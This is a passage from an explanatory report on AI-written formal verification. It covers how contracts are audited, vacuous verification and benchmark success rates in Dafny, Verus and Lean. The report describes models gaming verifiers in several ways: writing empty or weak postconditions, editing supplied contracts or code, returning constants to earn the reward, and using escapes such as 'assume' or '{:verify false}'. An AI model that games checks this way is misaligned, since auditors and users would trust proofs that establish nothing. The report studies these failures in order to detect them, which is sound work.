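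A short invariant may leave out a lot. If it requires only that a list stay sorted, a function that should insert a number but instead empties the list still satisfies it. To rule that out, the reviewer also needs a contract for insertion, and probably one for each of the other functions.

The case on the other side is that a full specification can be as long as the code and just as easy to get wrong. Lahiri discusses a request to remove every number that occurs more than once, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 3, 4. One line of Python is enough for the program. His postcondition, adapted here to call the input `xs`, needs two:

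```python
# a correct program
result = [x for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1]

# the postcondition
assert all(xs.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
assert all(x in result for x in xs if xs.count(x) == 1)
```

The postcondition is also incomplete. It accepts the result 1, 1, 3, 4 because each of those numbers occurs exactly once in the input and nothing is missing, so a function meant to remove duplicates could pass even if it added one.

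Experts make such mistakes when they review specifications too. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements that two arrays share. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", although its main line was:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> (InArray(a, x) && InArray(b, x))
```

This requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but it doesn't require every shared element to be in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Changing `==>` to `<==>` fixes this. The reviewers missed the gap, but an automated check of the kind covered in the next section found it. Djinnlang's rule that a specification must allow only one output would also have caught it.

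Specifications seem easiest to audit when the code is long for reasons that don't affect its purpose, such as speed. The requirement for zlib, for example, is three lines long. Tax software is less promising, because much of it is a list of cases that the specification would have to repeat. Lahiri points out that most software development consists of changing existing code. A contract still applies after a switch to a faster algorithm, but a new requirement means revising it, and the reviewer has to judge which parts of the old contract should still hold.

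Siu and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of what a specification allows, or asking them to choose between several specifications instead of approving one. They haven't tested either idea. For the duplicates function, a tool could search for unusual outputs that satisfy the postcondition and show them to the reviewer. A reviewer who had approved the two assertions would probably still object to the output 1, 1, 3, 4.

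## What does a passed verification leave unproved?

A verifier checks code against whatever contract it receives, so an agent that writes its own contract can pass with code that does the wrong thing. Vacuous verification is a passed check that establishes little or nothing about what the user wanted. Vempaty and colleagues illustrate it with the list maximum. In the simplest case, the method has no postcondition:

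```dafny
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
{
  best := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts this method because, without a postcondition, it has almost nothing to prove. Adding `ensures best >= 0` barely helps. The verification condition becomes `|xs| > 0 ⇒ 0 >= 0`, which is true, so Dafny still accepts a method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. The correct program would fail this contract, since the largest number in the list −4, −2 is negative. An agent that tried the right algorithm first would get an error, and could remove it by returning 0.

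### Acceptance, binding and fidelity

Vempaty and colleagues propose replacing the single figure that most studies report with three measures. Verifier acceptance is the share of programs that the verifier passes. Binding measures whether an accepted program's postcondition refers to the specification. Fidelity measures whether the specification captures what the user asked for.

Their test for binding is the check on names that VCG runs. Suppose that a method has n postconditions, E₁ to Eₙ, and that its specification is in a separate file S. Let Preds(S) be the predicates and functions that S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ. The method passes if:

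```
n ≥ 1  ∧  (for some i and some p in Preds(S):  p in Ids(Eᵢ))
```

Only one postcondition has to name something from the specification, so the others can state minor facts directly. The table applies all three measures to four versions of `Largest`:

| Postcondition | Code | Dafny accepts | Passes the binding test | Rules out 0 for 5, 3, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Returns 0 | Yes | No | No |
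| `best >= 0` | Returns 0 | Yes | No | No |
| `IsMaximum(xs, best)`, which S defines as `best >= 0` | Returns 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| `best` is in the list and nothing exceeds it | Returns the maximum | Yes | No | Yes |

As the last two rows show, the binding test can be wrong in both directions.

### What Dafny accepted from the chatbot's pipeline

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the pipeline of Li and colleagues' chatbot with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it 10 times on each problem in three sets of Python tasks:

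| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 (99.1%) | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9,731 (92.2%) |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs that pass the binding test | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition. For these, Dafny proved that the code finishes and never reads outside a list, but nothing about whether its results were right. The only evidence that most of the code was right is that 1,519 of the 1,640 attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. An auditor who saw "99.1% verified" would probably assume that the proofs had shown the code to be right.

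The researchers warn against reading the 1.9% as the share of meaningful proofs. Another 3.4% of the accepted HumanEval programs had a postcondition that referred to nothing in a specification file, and some of these could be complete contracts. The binding test also reflects a convention of VCG, which the same researchers built. The combined 5.3% seems fairer because it includes both kinds of postcondition.

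The prompt may explain much of the gap, because its worked example has no postcondition and most of Claude's programs also lacked one. Vempaty and colleagues therefore see the acceptance figure, rather than the pipeline, as the problem. They note that they tested only one model and didn't vary the prompt.

Completely empty contracts seem much rarer when the task is to write a contract. In *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five models wrote contracts and proofs for existing code in 762 Verus tasks. Only 104 of the 7,081 accepted programs had a contract that Verus could prove was empty, meaning that every output satisfied the postcondition or no input satisfied the precondition. The tool and most of the models were different, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

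In all three Python benchmarks, programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than programs without one. On HumanEval, 80.2% of the 86 programs with a postcondition passed, compared with 94.2% of the 1,539 without one. The model may have written more postconditions for harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that writing a contract makes code worse.

### Verified programs that fail their tests

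VCG ships a component as verified only if it passes the binding test, but a program whose components are all verified can still fail. Vempaty and colleagues tested the Rust programs in which every component had a verified contract, using tests the agents had never seen. On MBPP-Rust, a set of short programming tasks, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%). On a set of LeetCode problems, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

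A weak contract is only one possible reason for these failures. The compiler from Dafny to Rust could have changed the program's meaning, the code that connects the program to the tests could be faulty, or a test could expect the wrong answer. A correct program can also run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many failures each cause produced.

Verified programs can fail tests mainly because of resource limits. *AxDafny* compiled 127 verified programs for easy and medium competition problems to Python and ran the original tests. 89 of the programs failed by exceeding the time or memory limit, and none gave a wrong answer. Python is slower than Rust, so VCG's failures may have a different mix of causes.

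### Running a contract on wrong answers

Running the contract itself tests fidelity more directly. For the list 5, 3, 7, a good postcondition should accept only 7. The postcondition `best >= 0` wrongly accepts 0, and `best in xs` alone wrongly accepts 3.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains an early version of this idea. It is a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks with right and wrong outputs for each. One task is to remove the element at position 2, counting from 0, from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The right answer is 1, 2, 4, 5. The wrong answers include 1, 2, 4, which is too short, 2, 2, 4, 5, which changes an element before the gap, and 1, 2, 4, 4, which changes one after it. Each of these breaks exactly one of the three clauses in the postcondition, so a contract missing one clause will accept the wrong answer that breaks it.

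*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) automates the check for Verus with a tool called Post2Exe. It translates a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A clause about every position in a list becomes a loop over those positions. A clause about every integer would need a loop that never ends, so Post2Exe leaves such postconditions to human reviewers.

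The correct outputs come from a reference program that an online judge has accepted. To get wrong ones, the researchers had a language model write plausible but faulty versions of that program, used a tool to make small code changes such as swapping `<` for `>`, and altered correct outputs directly. The average problem has about 250 correct outputs and 2,250 wrong ones.

Post2Exe could translate 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions and found that 60 of them accepted a wrong output. Expert reviewers had missed these mistakes. One task asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is missing. The postcondition had clauses for −1 and for results of 0 or more, but none for other negative numbers, so it accepted the answer −9, −8. Post2Exe is less useful on harder problems, where contracts tend to be more complex. It could not translate 18.0%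 of the postconditions for hard LeetCode problems, compared with 5.3% for easy ones.

The same task shows why testing the code isn't enough. When Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for a contract, code and proof, it wrote a correct binary search and proved it against the postcondition `result.len() == 2`. Verus accepted the program, and it passed every test. An auditor who saw only those two results would think the proof covered the search, but it covered only the length of the answer.

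VCG often had a similar problem. Of its fully verified LeetCode programs, 1,316 passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues compared the contracts of those programs with the benchmark's, and only 535 (40.7%) passed the comparison. The comparison also requires an equivalent precondition, so the other programs don't all have weak postconditions.

Tests of a contract cover only the chosen cases. Of the 7,081 accepted programs in VerusEval, 4,749 passed every available test of their contracts, but Verus could prove only 3,000 of those contracts equivalent to the benchmark's own. A failed proof attempt doesn't establish that two contracts differ. Wang and colleagues also deliberately weakened 415 postconditions, and the tests caught 334 of them. Choosing wrong outputs that each break a different clause, as VERINA does, might catch more.

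### Rebuilding the code from its contract

*Clover* (2023) checks a contract without a list of wrong answers by testing whether three descriptions of the same function agree: the code, the formal annotations and an English summary. Dafny checks that the code satisfies the annotations. To find out whether the annotations are too weak, the system has a language model write new code from the annotations alone, then compares it with the original. Further checks compare the English with the annotations and with the code.

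Suppose the code for `Largest` is correct but its only postcondition is `best in xs`. A model given only this contract could reasonably write code that returns the first element. On 5, 3, 7, the original returns 7 and the new version returns 5, so the contract leaves something out. But if the original code also returned the first element, the two programs would agree, and the mistake would show up only when the contract is compared with the English. Judging whether an English sentence and a formula mean the same thing is hard to automate reliably, so that comparison is the weakest part of the method.

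### Keeping the agent away from the contract

AxDafny avoids the problem of judging a contract written by the agent, because the agent receives a contract and may not change it. After each attempt, a program confirms that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still in the file. A text search then rejects four constructs that let code pass without a full proof:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
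| `assume` | Dafny takes a statement as true without proof |
| `{:axiom}` | Dafny accepts a specification without proof |
| `{:verify false}` | Dafny skips the check |
| `{:extern}` | Dafny trusts a function whose code is elsewhere |

If the file passes the search, Dafny checks it, and a second language model looks for tricks the search would miss. For example, an agent could keep the line `ensures IsMaximum(xs, best)` but redefine `IsMaximum` so that it is always true.

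With up to 20 attempts per problem, AxDafny solved 725 of the 782 tasks in DafnyBench (92.7%), compared with 86.2% for the best earlier system. Those tasks supply the code and the contract, so the agent only has to restore missing proof annotations. On 250 competition problems where it also had to write the code, AxDafny solved 56.4%, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones.

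These results mean little if the supplied contracts are weak, so the developers tested the contracts of their 250 problems before using them. They found no missing or trivially true postconditions. A language model compared each contract with the original problem and flagged 14 mistakes, which the developers corrected. One draft contract represented a set of chosen objects as a list but did not forbid repeats.

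They also tried to verify useless programs, such as ones that always return a constant or an empty result. None passed in the 234 cases where the developers could run this check. An auditor can easily do the same by replacing a method's body with `best := 0` and running the verifier again. If it still passes, the contract is too weak. This check needs no reference solution, unlike Post2Exe, but a contract that rejects constants can still accept programs that are wrong in subtler ways.

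### Why rewarding acceptance favours weak contracts

If code C satisfies a postcondition Q, it also satisfies any weaker postcondition Q′ that Q implies:

```
{P} C {Q}   and   Q ⇒ Q′     give     {P} C {Q′}
```

Weakening the postcondition Q can only add to the set of programs that satisfy the contract, and it usually makes the proof easier. Every program passes with the postcondition `true`, so an author who is free to weaken Q and only wants the code accepted does best to choose `true`.

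Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs, turns this into a practical problem. *Re:Form* (2025) reports that a model rewarded whenever Dafny accepted its contracts learned to write weak ones. Its developers added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference. With P₀ and Q₀ as the reference precondition and postcondition, the new postcondition Q must satisfy:

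```
P₀  ⇒  (Q ⇒ Q₀)
```

The contract `best >= 0` fails this condition on the list 5, 3, 7, because the answer 0 satisfies Q but not Q₀. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without that rule, a trivial contract that verifies could score higher than a substantive one that doesn't, and the model would learn to write trivial contracts.

The same pressure exists without training whenever an agent keeps revising until the verifier accepts. TrustedCode's model, for instance, wrote simpler postconditions when it couldn't prove complex ones. Acceptance rates can also mislead a team choosing between tools. In VerusEval, when both tools used GPT-4o, the verifier accepted 77.0% of programs from a version of the AutoVerus workflow adapted to write contracts, against 73.4% from StarVerus. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus version's postconditions were provably true of every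 output, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus.

### What an independent author adds

Having someone other than the agent write the contract removes the reward for weakening it, provided that the agent can't edit it. When Xie and colleagues supplied a contract and working code and asked only for a proof, models sometimes changed the contract or the code. These changes accounted for 36% of GPT-5.5's failures and 29% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Not all of them would have weakened the contract, but an automatic comparison with the original detects any change.

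A fixed contract can still be weak, and an agent rewarded for passing verification may exploit the weakness. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a training task called Cowbell Packing, whose postcondition required only that the result not be negative. The model earned the full reward by returning a constant. In other tasks, the supplied file contained a helper function that already gave the answer, and the model returned its result. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore audits the specification as well as freezing it, and the audit can overrule the verifier.

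Such weaknesses are common even in contracts that researchers prepared for others to use. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models at vericoding, which means writing code with a machine-checked proof that it meets a formal specification. In a small sample of the successful solutions, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another source. Xie and colleagues corrected 132 of their 1,006 specifications before release.

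An independent author's mistakes are less dangerous than an agent's, though, because the author is no more likely to make them when the code is wrong. An independent author might forget the clause requiring the result to be in the list, but an agent that can't prove that clause has a reason to drop it.

Comparing several independent contracts for the same task can also expose a gap in one of them. VerusEval's reference contract for a function that finds the smallest number in an array didn't require the result to be in the array, apparently because someone lost that clause when translating the task from Dafny. Verus accepted 11 contracts that five models wrote for this task, and all 11 included the missing clause. Wang and colleagues added it to the reference contract, and the original code still passed.

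## How often do current models produce code that verifies?

Published success rates from 2025 and 2026 range from below 7% to 100%, and much of that range comes from differences in the task. For a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, a model doing a proof-only task receives the contract and working code and writes only the loop invariants. In a vericoding task, it receives the contract and writes the code and invariants. In an end-to-end task, it receives the request in English and writes all three.

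A failed proof attempt does an auditor little harm, because the auditor can see that the proof is missing and someone can still read the code. The rates mostly show how often an auditor could skip that reading. The relevant rate is the vericoding rate when a person writes or approves the contract, and the end-to-end rate when the agent writes it, provided that somebody compared the agent's contract with an independent one. Proof-only rates apply to code that already exists and are weaker evidence about code that an agent writes.

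### The 2025 baseline

*A benchmark for vericoding*, from September 2025, collects 12,504 formal specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Its headline success rates, which count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, are 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The best single model in Dafny was Claude Opus 4.1, at 67.5%. GPT-5 was the best in both Verus, at 30.9%, and Lean, at 17.9%. These single-model rates are the better comparison for a team that uses one agent.

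The Lean rate also leaves out 4,006 tasks from one source because their specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. Of those tasks, 41.8% were solved by at least one model.

Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on the hardest set, and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Most tasks asked for a single function, and solutions typically took fewer than 100 lines. The models wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs. Longer solutions failed more often, but specification length was a poor predictor of failure. Adding an English description of the task made no significant difference.

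The averages combine task sources with very different success rates. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 5% in Verus and 13% in Lean. On 172 tasks from a set of verified Rust programs, they solved 96%, 78% and 44%, respectively. The same models would have scored much higher on a benchmark with more of the tasks from Rust programs.

Models already had high success rates in Dafny when they only had to write the proof. On the 782 programs of DafnyBench, the best success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 just over a year later.

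### The same tasks with a better procedure

In his MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen from the better-quality sources. He first kept the original procedure of five attempts with no reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved on the same tasks.

He then let the models reason before answering, kept each task's earlier attempts in the conversation, and added a tool for searching mathlib, Lean's library of proved mathematics. GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks with 10 calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

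The jump to 60.3% did not come from more proof attempts, since GPT-5.4 used most of its ten calls to search the library. It submitted a proof only about 3.5 times over a full run, fewer than the old procedure allowed. Extra calls did help on the hardest tasks, the 62 on large-number arithmetic, most of which would have seemed beyond the model if the test had stopped at 20 calls. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50.

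Weaker models gained less from the same budget. At 50 calls, GPT-5.4-mini reached 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash 38.1%. More elaborate organisation did not always help. When a parent agent suggested strategies to several helpers, GPT-5.4 solved only 67.8% with 50 calls shared among them.

Yao tested only Lean, so his 95% doesn't replace the 2025 figures for Dafny and Verus. He also used the benchmark's specifications unchanged, and some of them are weak, so a few of the proofs counted in the 95% may establish very little about the code.

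### Identical contracts in three languages

The gap between 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean could mean that Lean is harder for models or that the Lean tasks were harder. AlgoVeri, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms by Zhao and colleagues, removes the second possibility by using the same contracts in every language. Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 rounds of repair, solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex, with 8 rounds, solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in both Verus and Lean.

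Different task sets don't seem to explain the gap between Dafny and Lean. In the 2025 benchmark, the best single-model rate in Dafny was 3.8 times the best in Lean. With identical contracts, the Dafny rate was 5.2 times the Lean rate for Gemini and 3.7 times for Codex. The gap between Dafny and Verus varies more with the model. The Dafny rate was 2.2 times the Verus rate in the 2025 benchmark, 1.6 times for Gemini and 3.7 times for Codex.

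The choice of tasks affects the overall rates more. Both models are newer than those in the 2025 benchmark, yet both did worse in Dafny than Claude Opus 4.1 did there. Many AlgoVeri contracts concern a whole data structure. In a red-black tree, a self-balancing search tree, for example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement of neighbouring nodes preserves their order, but proving that insertion is correct requires showing that every path through the tree stays balanced. The models did reasonably well on sorting and simple data structures but solved almost none of the hardest graph problems in any language.

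Part of Lean's disadvantage may come from AlgoVeri's procedure rather than the language. The models in AlgoVeri worked from error messages, and in Lean they often cited lemmas that don't exist. Yao's agents had a library search tool, which addresses that mistake. Only rerunning AlgoVeri with such a tool would show how much of the gap would remain.

AlgoVeri's rates also exclude some programs that passed the verifier. A language model judged whether each program implemented the requested algorithm, which lowered Gemini's Dafny rate from 55.8% to 40.3% and halved Codex's 23.4% Lean rate. Some rejected programs had passed through cheating, while others met the contract with a simpler algorithm than the one requested. An auditor who cares only about correct results could accept the simpler programs, so the stricter rates understate success for that purpose.

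### Starting from English

VERINA and CLEVER both test the whole path from an English description to proved Lean code. They differ in how they score the contract the model writes. VERINA first has a language model try to prove that the contract matches a reference, but these attempts are rarely conclusive, so it mostly relies on tests. CLEVER requires a machine-checked proof that the contract and the reference are equivalent.

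When given the contract, the best single model in the 2025 benchmark solved 15.3% of VERINA's 189 tasks in Lean, and Yao now reports 96.3% for GPT-5.4. These are vericoding rates, so neither model had to interpret the English. According to Zhao and colleagues, Harmonic, a company that builds an AI prover, reported errors in 10% of the supplied specifications.

CLEVER has 161 tasks. In each, the model writes a contract from an English description and proves it equivalent to a reference contract, then writes code and proves that the code meets the reference. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best systems completed one task, with a limit of 600 seconds. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with coding agents that could query Lean and search its library. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59 tasks (37%), and Codex, running GPT-5.4,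 completed 56.

Errors in the benchmark caused many of the failures. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the 161 reference contracts to be wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings. One common mistake was writing "and" where the contract needed "implies". In the contract for the list maximum, that would change "if k is a position in the list, then `xs[k]` is at most `best`" to "k is a position in the list and `xs[k]` is at most `best`". Each version must hold for every integer k, and no code can satisfy the second because −1 is not a position in the list. Other faults made four tasks impossible, two because they depended on unsolved problems in mathematics.

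All 59 of Claude's successes were among the 78 tasks without such faults, a rate of 76%. On a more generous count, where Claude could prove its code against its own contract if that contract was a defensible reading of the English, it succeeded on 151 of 157 tasks (96%). The agents decided which readings were defensible, though the researchers inspected Claude's verdicts.

The 76% seems the better guide for an auditor, because a proof is of little use to a user who intended a different reading of the task. Thirteen tasks had a sound reference that no agent's contract matched, because the English allowed more than one reading.

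The faulty references also show how easily an agent can prove code against a wrong contract. Claude proved 104 programs correct against the references it was given, but 34 of those references were faulty. Trying to prove the code exposed only about half of the faults, while comparing the references with newly written contracts exposed most of them.

### VeriContest, from 7% to 100%

The lowest recent rates come from VeriContest, the set of 1,006 competition problems in Rust and Verus that Xie and colleagues assembled. They tested ten models on each part of the work separately and on all of it together. GPT-5.5 did best, with one attempt per task:

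| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write code from English | 97.5% |
| Write a contract from English | 57.2% |
| Prove given code against a given contract | 13.8% |
| Do all three from English | 6.8% |

Multiplying the first three rates gives 7.7%, close to the end-to-end rate, as one would expect if failures at each step were unrelated. The proof step accounts for most of the loss.

These proofs cannot be far beyond current models, because the researchers kept only problems that could be verified fairly quickly. A coding agent running GPT-5.3-Codex drafted most of the reference contracts, code and proofs, and people reviewed them. If the agent could not verify a problem in 20 minutes, an expert helped, and the researchers dropped the problem if it took more than another 20 minutes. They also left out problems that need features Verus doesn't support, such as floating-point arithmetic.

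By October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 proved the reference code correct for all 1,007 problems in the version they used. They work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier. The verifier translates the Rust code and its contract into Lean, where each specification becomes a theorem. An agent then has three hours and up to 40 official checks to prove the theorem, and may not change the code or the statement. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

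The agents' proofs passed the first official check for 71% of the theorems. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because the agents could run Lean on drafts as often as they liked before each check. The model and the proof language also differed, so the improvement has at least three possible causes.

The result also covers only proofs, so it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 could write the contracts, which GPT-5.5 got wrong more than 40% of the time. The proofs are about Lean translations of the contracts. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the translations against the benchmark's tests, reviewed another 171 individually, and reviewed a sample of 40 from the remaining 178. They found no translation that was wrong or weaker than the original.

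### Whole repositories

Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another, and most tests at that scale have given the model finished code and asked only for a proof. VeruSAGE, for example, has 849 proof tasks from eight Rust systems already verified with Verus (Ye, Lou and colleagues, *Vero*, 2026). It therefore doesn't test whether an agent would choose to write code it can prove correct.

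Vero, their own benchmark, tests both. It contains 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications in total. The researchers adapted the projects from real repositories, 30 of them in Python and the rest in Dafny, Verus or Coq (now called Rocq). The agent receives each project's data types, function signatures and specifications, and has to write every function and prove every specification.

With 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort completed 27 of the 43 projects (63%). Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 2. Every agent failed on the same 10 projects, even when it was given the code and only had to write the proofs.

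GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, compared with the 63% of projects it completed. An auditor would still have to read the code behind each unproved specification, because the agent's code may be wrong. The two figures also show that the failures cluster in certain projects. The average project has 63 specifications, and if each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete a project of that size less than once in a thousand attempts.

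The failures cluster because a project's specifications often depend on the same missing facts. One of Vero's examples is a bank ledger with a specification that a new account starts with a balance of zero, which follows from the definitions of two functions. Suppose another specification said that no series of transfers changes the total amount of money. The agent would first have to prove that one withdrawal lowers the total by the right amount and that one deposit raises it by the same amount. It could then prove that a single transfer preserves the total, and extend the result to any series by induction. If it never finds the fact about a single transfer, every specification that relies on it fails.

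The measurements fit this explanation. In completed projects, about three-quarters of the lines of proof were in helper theorems that the agent had invented, and nearly all of these projects used at least one helper for several specifications. Ye and colleagues used one set of GPT-5.5's proofs to identify the helpers each specification needed, then measured how often other runs proved the same specifications. When agents also had to write the code, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper and 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

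Referring to another module did not by itself make a specification much harder to prove. Specifications that called the same function repeatedly failed 11.7 percentage points more often than others in the same project, and those that used a supplied definition failed 14.9 points more often. Proofs across modules therefore seem to fail because they need longer chains of reasoning, rather than because they cross a file boundary.

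Agents that wrote their own code could avoid some difficult proofs. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the reference code. But in 17 other cases, an agent completed the proofs for the supplied code and failed when it wrote its own. A change to one function can break proofs elsewhere in the project, and agents rarely revised their code when they got stuck on a proof. They usually settled on their code in the first half of the run and spent the rest on proofs.

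The 90-minute limit held back Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were still writing proofs when time ran out. These models are also older than the ones that Serbanuta and colleagues used, so Vero's rates may be out of date.

### Comparing the rates

| Date | Model | Benchmark | Task | Language | Budget per task | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Dafny | 5 attempts* | 67.5% |
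| Sep 2025 | GPT-5 | Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Verus | 5 attempts* | 30.9% |
| Sep 2025 | GPT-5 | Vericoding benchmark | Code and proof | Lean | 5 attempts* | 17.9% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | AlgoVeri | Code and proof | Dafny | 15 repair rounds | 40.3% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | AlgoVeri | Code and proof | Verus | 15 repair rounds | 24.7% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | AlgoVeri | Code and proof | Lean | 15 repair rounds | 7.8% |
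| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Vericoding benchmark, 423 tasks | Code and proof | Lean | 50 calls | 95.0% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CLEVER, all 161 tasks | From English | Lean | Up to 3 runs for the contract, 1 for the code | 37% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CLEVER, 78 sound tasks | From English | Lean | The same | 76% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | VeriContest | Proof only | Verus | 1 attempt | 13.8% |
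| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | VeriContest | From English | Verus | 1 attempt | 6.8% |
| Aug 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Vero | Code and proof, whole project | Lean | 90 minutes | 63% |
| Oct 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | VeriContest | Proof only | Lean | 40 checks, 3 hours per theorem | 100% |

*Ten attempts on the large-number tasks.

The number of runs or turns a model is allowed can change which model looks better. In AlgoVeri, the open model GPT-OSS-120B solved 7.0% of the Lean tasks in one run, slightly fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. With ten runs, it solved 14.3%, nearly twice Gemini's single-run rate. *WybeCoder* reports that Claude 4.5 Opus solved 62.1% of a version of CLEVER adapted to code with loops and changing variables, but it used 16 agents with up to 32 turns each, or up to 512 turns per problem.

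Repair loops help some models much more than others. In AlgoVeri, Gemini's verification rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. When Zhao and colleagues held the total number of attempts constant, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well starting over each time as repairing its mistakes. A one-attempt test therefore understates what a model like Gemini can do in ordinary use, where an agent can rerun the verifier.

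Models are easier to compare by cost than by number of attempts, because cost includes reasoning, searches and failures. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten of their theorems to nine models at five levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every level for about $0.40 each. Claude Fable 5.1 also proved all ten every time, at $3.59 to $7.97 each. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none. Serbanuta and colleagues call these figures indications, because the sample is small and has few hard theorems.

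A model may also have seen a task or its solution during training, which is known as contamination. CLEVER's tasks come from the widely used HumanEval set, and VeriContest's come from public competition sites. Serbanuta and colleagues point out that Opus 5.5 found nearly the same loop invariant as VeriContest's own proof for one problem. They can vouch that the agent didn't see that proof during the run, but the benchmark had been public since May 2026, so its proofs could have been in the model's training data.

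Vero is less exposed to contamination because its Lean specifications and reference code were new. AI agents drafted them, the researchers reviewed them, and no Lean solutions were public. The original repositories were public, though, and some contain proofs in other languages. Contamination is also unlikely to explain the improvement that Yao measured, from 24.6% of tasks solved to 95.0%, because GPT-5.4 had the same training in both cases.

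## What has been proved about real software with AI-written proofs?

Before language models could help, experts had proved only a handful of large programs correct, and each one took years. Besides seL4, the best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification.

The developers of seL4 reported in 2009 that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and that its proof, including libraries, had about 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of code. The work took 20 person-years, about 11 of them on this particular kernel and the rest on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. In the same year, Xavier Leroy, who led the work on CompCert, reported that it had 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. Roughly 14% of the lines were the compiler and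 76% its proof, a ratio of about five to one. Leroy had written the compiler as functions in the proof assistant's own language, which are easier to reason about than the pointers and shared memory of a C kernel.

In both projects, the people who wrote the proof could also adapt the code to make the proof easier. In most of the projects from 2026, an AI instead writes the proof for finished code that other people wrote.

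### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

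Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. It needs a fuzz test, a short piece of code that passes each input to the library. For an image library, it could look like this:

```c
int fuzz_test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    image *img = decode_image(data, size);
    free_image(img);
    return 0;
}
```

Nothing in this test describes the picture that should come out. But it does imply a requirement, which is that the library must survive whatever bytes it receives. Claude turned such tests into formal specifications. In simplified form, they look like this:

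```
for every data with size < 64 MB:
    fuzz_test(data, size) ends normally
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test entry points end normally, which rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. No fuzzer could establish this for even one entry point by running it, because the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

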